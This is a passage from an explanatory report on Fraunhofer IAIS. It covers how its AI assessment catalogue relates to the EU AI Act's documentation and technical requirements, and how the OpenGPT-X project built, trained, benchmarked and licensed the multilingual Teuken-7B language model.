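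Systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduces its lending model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside these requirements for years. This weakens one motive for commissioning an assessment now and gives the bank a reason not to improve the model.

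The evidence shows no standard beyond the draft stage. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which DIN issued for comment in February 2026, is the German edition of prEN 18286, on quality management systems for the AI Act. After the amendment, the law firm COBALT still described harmonised standards and the systems for conformity assessment as under development. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal cites it, so a draft gives none.

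No edition of the catalogue gives a presumption of conformity, because it is a research institute's guideline and only harmonised standards and common specifications give that presumption. A provider may still use the catalogue, but must show by its own argument that the result meets the law.

### What the documentation must contain

That argument belongs in the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the minimum contents of that documentation. According to the 2021 catalogue, it covers points 1, 2, 3, 5 and part of point 8 of the annex. These numbers follow the Commission's draft of April 2021, whose Annex IV had eight points. The annex has nine points in the Act in force, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) with the latest changes marked.

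| Point in the final Annex IV | Point in the 2021 draft | Catalogue's claim in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description of the system | 1 | covered |
| 2. Components and development process | 2 | covered |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | 3 | covered |
| 4. Why the performance metrics are appropriate | no separate point | – |
| 5. Risk management system | 4 | not claimed |
| 6. Changes during the system's life | 5 | covered |
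| 7. Standards applied, or other solutions | 6 | not claimed |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | 7 | not claimed |
| 9. Monitoring after the system is on the market | 8 | partly covered |

In the final text's numbering, the catalogue's claimed coverage is points 1, 2, 3 and 6 and part of 9. Anyone who applies the old numbers to the final text will wrongly conclude that the claim includes the risk management system and part of the declaration of conformity.

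Even the translated claim needs checking, because legislators also changed the wording within the points. For example, point 2 now lists cybersecurity measures separately, and the catalogue leaves out hardware security. The catalogue may do better than claimed on the new point 4. It requires developers to justify the measures they choose, so the bank would already have most of what it needs for that point.

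Point 7 gives the catalogue a modest role in law. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead, and the bank could name the catalogue in that description. Smaller companies may give all this information on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up and notified bodies will have to accept.

### How the dimensions match the Act

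The Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. Most of the catalogue's dimensions have a counterpart among them.

| Dimension | Closest provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Article 10, data and data governance | The Act requires providers to look for bias in their data but prescribes no measure of fairness for the outputs |
| Autonomy and control | Article 14, human oversight | The Act concentrates on the people who oversee the system; the catalogue also considers users and affected people |
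| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13, logs and instructions for use | The Act prescribes automatic logging and the contents of the instructions |
| Reliability | Article 15, accuracy and robustness | The Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions |
| Safety and security | Article 15, cybersecurity; Article 9, risk management | The catalogue excludes security problems that are not specific to AI |
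| Data protection | none in Articles 9 to 15 | Separate EU law on personal data applies |

A deeper difference is that the provider of a high-risk system has no general option to skip requirements by rating a risk as low. The Graz researchers could skip transparency and "safety and security" for RIOT on that basis, but Articles 13 and 15 apply however minor the provider thinks the damage would be.

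The risk management that Article 9 requires is also broader than the catalogue's risk analysis. It must continue throughout the system's life and account for foreseeable misuse. The catalogue's material on control of dynamics helps with this, but the 2021 edition did not claim to cover the description of a risk management system.

The largest gap comes from the catalogue's focus on products. Article 17 requires a company-wide quality management system that covers who is responsible for what, how the company manages data, and how it reports serious incidents to the authorities. Article 27 also requires lenders to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system to judge creditworthiness. The institute addresses some of these requirements with a paid service. Its 2024 AI governance framework divides the Act's rules into more than 80 controls across the life of an AI system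 and also covers company processes and responsibilities.

The new edition of the catalogue, with its references to the Act, may narrow these gaps, but it cannot close the gap in legal status.

### Did the catalogue influence the Act?

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The catalogue appeared in July and cites it, so the catalogue cannot have shaped the proposal.

The 2019 white paper's list of concerns resembles the AI Act's requirements, but this doesn't show that the paper influenced the Act, although it appeared early enough to have done so. The catalogue that succeeded it took its dimensions partly from EU recommendations, and the Commission drew on the same body of work, so the similarities could come from that shared source.

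Negotiators could have read the catalogue in the three years between the proposal and the final text. The new point 4 of Annex IV, on the choice of performance metrics, is the sort of change Fraunhofer IAIS would have welcomed, but it is obvious enough that negotiators could have added it without the catalogue. Tracing it to the catalogue would require an amendment, a consultation response or a drafting note that refers to the catalogue.

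The case that the catalogue has influenced practice is stronger. In *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, Meyer-Vitali (2025) names it as an important source on standards and testing, alongside the BSI's criteria for AI cloud services and the DIN roadmap. Meyer-Vitali works outside Fraunhofer, at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Kutz and colleagues also call the catalogue important, though they belong to Fraunhofer. Together with the trials in Graz, these mentions show that specialists know the catalogue and that some have used it.

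They do not show that anyone has used the catalogue to make a binding decision. It would be much stronger evidence if the TÜV organisations cited the catalogue in their final criteria, because inspectors would then grant or refuse certificates based partly on it. Hesse names TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, as the developer of the programme and does not mention the catalogue.

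## Building and evaluating a European language model

Fraunhofer IAIS has also built Teuken-7B, a language model, which is the kind of model that assessors find hardest to examine. It has seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It came out of OpenGPT-X, a project to train an openly available model for research and industry that works in all 24 official languages of the European Union.

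According to TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024), the project started in January 2022 with ten partners and about €14 million from Germany's economics ministry. Fraunhofer IAIS led it with a sister institute, Fraunhofer IIS. The other partners were the research centre in Jülich, TU Dresden, DFKI, the AI company Aleph Alpha, the cloud provider IONOS, the claims processor ControlExpert, the broadcaster WDR and the German AI Association. The project ended in March 2025.

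The two Fraunhofer institutes had already worked together on SPEAKER, a project begun in 2020 to build a German voice-assistant platform for companies. The German AI Association argued more broadly for European models in the LEAM feasibility study of January 2023 and called for a computing centre dedicated to training them.

### Collecting text in 24 languages

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web and publishes the result. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team cleaned it. After a program had identified the language, the team discarded pages with fewer than five lines, pages on which more than half the characters were not letters, and pages made up mostly of short lines. They also scored each page with a small language model trained on adult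 websites and removed pages whose text the model could easily predict, because these resembled pornography.

The team then removed near-duplicates using MinHash, which reduces each page to a short fingerprint so that a computer can find pages that share most of their text without comparing every pair in full. They looked for duplicates only within the same crawl and language. They cite research that found this preserves more variety, but it also means a page could remain once in each of the 60 crawls they used.

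Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) explain in *Progress Report* that the quality filters removed about 90 per cent of the documents and the search for duplicates removed half of the rest, leaving about 5 per cent. Web text still supplied 87 per cent of the 4 trillion tokens (units of text) on which the team trained v0.4, the first public version. The rest came from curated collections such as Wikipedia, scientific articles, laws and source code.

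The team's rule was to exclude any curated collection with a problematic licence. Yet Brandizzi and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the collections they processed have restrictive licences, many of which limit commercial use, and that they could not determine the licence of some others. The figure shows how hard it is to follow such a rule at this scale, but not how much restricted text went into Teuken, because the training runs used only part of this material. Readers can see the problem only because the team published a list of its collections with their licences, which many developers don't do.

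The project's publications give the non-English share of v0.4's training data as either about 50 or about 60 per cent. The higher figure counts source code as non-English. The tokens were 41.7 per cent English, 50.8 per cent the other 23 languages and 7.5 per cent code. For v0.6, which the team trained on 6 trillion tokens, the totals work out at about 46 per cent English, 45 per cent other languages and 9 per cent code.

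The 23 languages have very unequal shares of the v0.4 data. German makes up 8.7 per cent and Estonian 0.4 per cent. Irish has about 550 million tokens, one for every 3,000 in English.

### Why the tokenizer matters

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build that vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If most of the text used to build the vocabulary is English, most of the merges produce pieces of English words, and words in other languages stay in fragments.

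The following sentences have the same meaning. The cuts are invented, but typical of what happens.

| Sentence | Vocabulary | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed limit applies here | mainly English | The · speed · limit · applies · here | 5 |
| Hier gilt die Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung | mainly English | H · ier · g · ilt · die · Ges · ch · wind · ig · ke · its · beg · ren · z · ung | 15 |
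| Hier gilt die Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung | multilingual | Hier · gilt · die · Geschwindigkeits · begrenzung | 5 |

The model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so with the English vocabulary, the German sentence needs about three times as much computation as the English one. It also takes up three times as much of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

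In *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023) measured these effects by training 24 models of 2.6 billion parameters, half on English and half on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Within each group, the models differed only in their tokenizers, which varied in method, software library and vocabulary size, from 33,000 to 100,000 units. As baselines, the team added an English and a multilingual model with the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's English-centred model of 2019. The 26 models took about 59,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs).

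The study's best-known result is that an unsuitable tokenizer can raise training costs by up to 68 per cent. That figure is for German text and compares the most expensive English tokenizer with the cheapest multilingual one, which also had a smaller vocabulary. When the method, library and vocabulary size are the same, the extra cost is between 44 and 63 per cent, based on the study's figures. The calculation also assumes a fixed set of documents. Developers who train on a fixed number of tokens would spend no more, but they would train their model on less German text.

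The computation needed per word is the computation per token multiplied by the average number of tokens per word, called fertility. A larger vocabulary lowers fertility but increases the computation per token, because the model has to choose among more candidates. In the study, enlarging the vocabulary beyond 50,000 units always increased the total computation. The most accurate multilingual model nevertheless had a vocabulary of 100,000 units, while 33,000 were enough for English.

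The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Ali and colleagues warn in their abstract of "severe downstream performance degradation" when developers use an English-centred tokenizer for a multilingual model, but they tested this only with the GPT-2 baseline. That baseline averaged 39.4 per cent across the multilingual tasks, against 41.4 per cent for the best model. Results on single tasks varied far more. Accuracy in sorting German news articles by topic ranged from 15 to 43 per cent depending on the tokenizer, and guessing would give 11. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of a small difference is due to chance. Ali and colleagues also found that low fertility did not reliably predict good results, so a developer can't choose a tokenizer by counting tokens alone.

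*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites the study along with TokSuite, a 2026 paper by Altıntaş and colleagues on how tokenizers affect the behaviour of language models.

OpenGPT-X built its own tokenizer for all 24 languages. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks*, processing a German text with this tokenizer takes 22 per cent more computation than processing the English equivalent with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. With the tokenizer of the French model Mistral 7B v0.3, the extra computation is 148 per cent for Hungarian and 449 per cent for Greek.

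### Training on JUWELS

The team trained Teuken on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer in Jülich with 936 nodes of four GPUs each. The work took 812,321 GPU hours, equivalent to about 33 days on 1,024 GPUs, the most they used at once. Hardware failures became more frequent when a run used more than 64 GPUs, so the team saved the model regularly and had the system resubmit interrupted jobs automatically.

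In trials on smaller models, Ali and colleagues got the best results from a new optimiser and from a learning rate four times as high as the baseline. (The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters.) They acknowledge that they did not risk these changes on the full model. They copied the learning rate of Llama 2 because they had little experience at this scale and feared that training would become unstable. A failed run would have used up computing time that a public project can't easily replace.

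### Instruction tuning

Training on web text produces a base model, which can only continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests paired with good answers. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* lists 210,176 such examples. English and German account for three quarters of them, and nearly nine tenths of the German ones are machine translations from English. Most of the other languages have between 1,900 and 3,800 examples each. Croatian and Latvian have none, although the research version of v0.4 covers all 24 languages.

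The project's claim that Teuken reflects European norms and values is doubtful. Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*, the project page, infers this from the mix of languages, but many of the German examples began as English conversations with ChatGPT, and none of the benchmarks the project reports measures values.

For v0.6 the team added a second stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The training data for both stages included examples from ARC and HellaSwag, two of the four tests the project uses to compare Teuken with other models.

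### Testing with translated questions

In July 2024 the project launched the European LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models based on well-known English tests. ARC and MMLU consist of multiple-choice questions, and MMLU covers more than 50 subjects. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA tests whether it can tell true statements from false ones. The project used machine translation to extend the tests to 21 languages. It left out Croatian, Irish and Maltese because the translations were not good enough, so the ranking has no results for three of the languages that Teuken is meant to serve.

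Translation gives every language the same questions, which makes scores comparable, but it can also introduce errors. German, for example, has two words for fruit. A tomato is a *Frucht*, the botanical term, but not *Obst*, the kind people eat for dessert. If the translation program uses *Obst* in "Is a tomato a fruit?", a model that correctly answers no loses the point because the English answer is yes. In HellaSwag, clumsy wording can make the right ending sound wrong. Even a perfect translation of an American exam question does not test what a Finnish pupil learns at school.

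The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 21 languages. Salamandra is a Spanish model that also aims to cover European languages.

| Instruction-tuned model | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B commercial v0.4 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 43.0 | 53.1 |
| Teuken-7B v0.6 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
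| Salamandra 7B | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 52.7 |

Fraunhofer IAIS's November 2024 press release, *Multilingual and Open Source*, ranked the research version of Teuken v0.4 ahead of all its rivals on average. That average left out MMLU, the test of the four on which Teuken did worst. With MMLU included, the commercial version of v0.4 ranks behind both Llama and Salamandra.

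Version 0.6 has the highest average even when MMLU is included, but the fine-tuning data make the lead hard to interpret. The instruction-tuned v0.6 model scored 3 points higher than the base model on ARC, 4 on HellaSwag and 12 on TruthfulQA, but about the same on MMLU. The fine-tuning data included examples from ARC and HellaSwag, as well as preference data aimed at truthfulness. Training on similar questions is legitimate if the test questions themselves are excluded, but it may improve a model's scores more than its usefulness.

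For the instruction-tuned models, the results by language, averaged over the four tests, support the case for multilingual training better than the overall average does.

| Language | Teuken v0.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Salamandra 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.5 | 69.2 | 60.9 |
| Spanish | 59.7 | 61.8 | 56.6 |
| French | 59.2 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| German | 58.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |
| Polish | 57.6 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
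| Finnish | 55.0 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Lithuanian | 54.3 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| Latvian | 53.7 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Estonian | 53.5 | 47.2 | 51.0 |

Teuken v0.6 beats Llama in 12 of the 21 languages, mostly smaller ones, and loses in English and the other large western European languages. Its scores vary by 10 points between its best and worst languages, compared with 22 for Llama. Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens, of which only 8 per cent were non-English according to Fraunhofer IAIS, so Teuken's more balanced data probably explains part of the difference. Llama still does better on MMLU in every language, so a company that needs factual knowledge would have had reason to prefer it even in Estonian.

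The project also tested how often the models produce toxic text. The research version of v0.4 ranked in the middle of the models compared. For the last 2 trillion tokens of v0.6's training, the team added a filter trained to detect adult content. In a test in five languages, the instruction-tuned v0.6 gave toxic answers to 7.6 per cent of the prompts, against 17.3 per cent for Llama. Ali and colleagues attribute this result to the filtering together with instruction tuning.

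### Licences and legal duties

Anyone may download Teuken for free. The project released v0.4 in a research version and a version under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The research version scores one or two per cent higher because its fine-tuning included data that the owners had not cleared for commercial use. Version 0.6 is licensed for non-commercial use only. Companies can therefore build products only on the weaker model, although the same public grant helped pay for the better one.

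At first the project did not publish the v0.4 base model and asked interested parties to get in touch. Fraunhofer IAIS explained that base models are especially likely to produce offensive or harmful content. The v0.6 base model, however, is openly available for non-commercial use. A later edition of Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X* repeats the warning but does not explain the change of policy. The extra filtering may have played a part.

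The same page gives "Currently no" as the answer to a question about the EU AI Act, explaining that the Act will not apply until August 2025 and that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Parts of the Act applied earlier, but the explanation fits the rules for general-purpose models. Version 0.4 clearly qualifies for the 2027 deadline. The page gives no release date for v0.6, so a reader cannot check whether that version does too.

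### Reception and later projects

The praise at the launch came from people with a stake in the project. Franziska Brantner, then parliamentary state secretary at the ministry that funded it, said Teuken would strengthen Germany's and Europe's digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou of the German AI Association, a project partner, called OpenGPT-X an example of what public money and a broad consortium can achieve. The most specific criticism comes from the developers, who report weaknesses in mathematics, coding and reasoning. In the model cards, they advise against using Teuken for mathematics or code.

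Some evidence suggests that Teuken has reached users. IONOS, a project partner, presents it to cloud customers as a sovereign German model in *Teuken 7B*. NVIDIA (2025), which was not a partner, added the commercial v0.4 to its catalogue in July 2025. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, has listed 898 monthly downloads for that version and 2,003 for the newer v0.6, the latter on OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-instruct-v0.6*. The download numbers are modest, and neither a download nor a catalogue entry shows that a company relies on the model.

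Teuken's training text ends in September 2023, and the models it is compared with date from 2024. Small open models have improved so much since then that the scores in these comparisons are not a sound basis for choosing one in late 2026. Teuken's advantage in the Baltic languages is still informative because it shows what a different mix of training data could achieve at the time.

The institute has continued this work in European consortia. TrustLLM, an EU-funded project that began with the Germanic languages, helped pay for both the tokenizer study and Teuken. Fraunhofer IAIS is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM, a larger consortium that started in February 2025 and aims to build a family of open models for the EU's languages.
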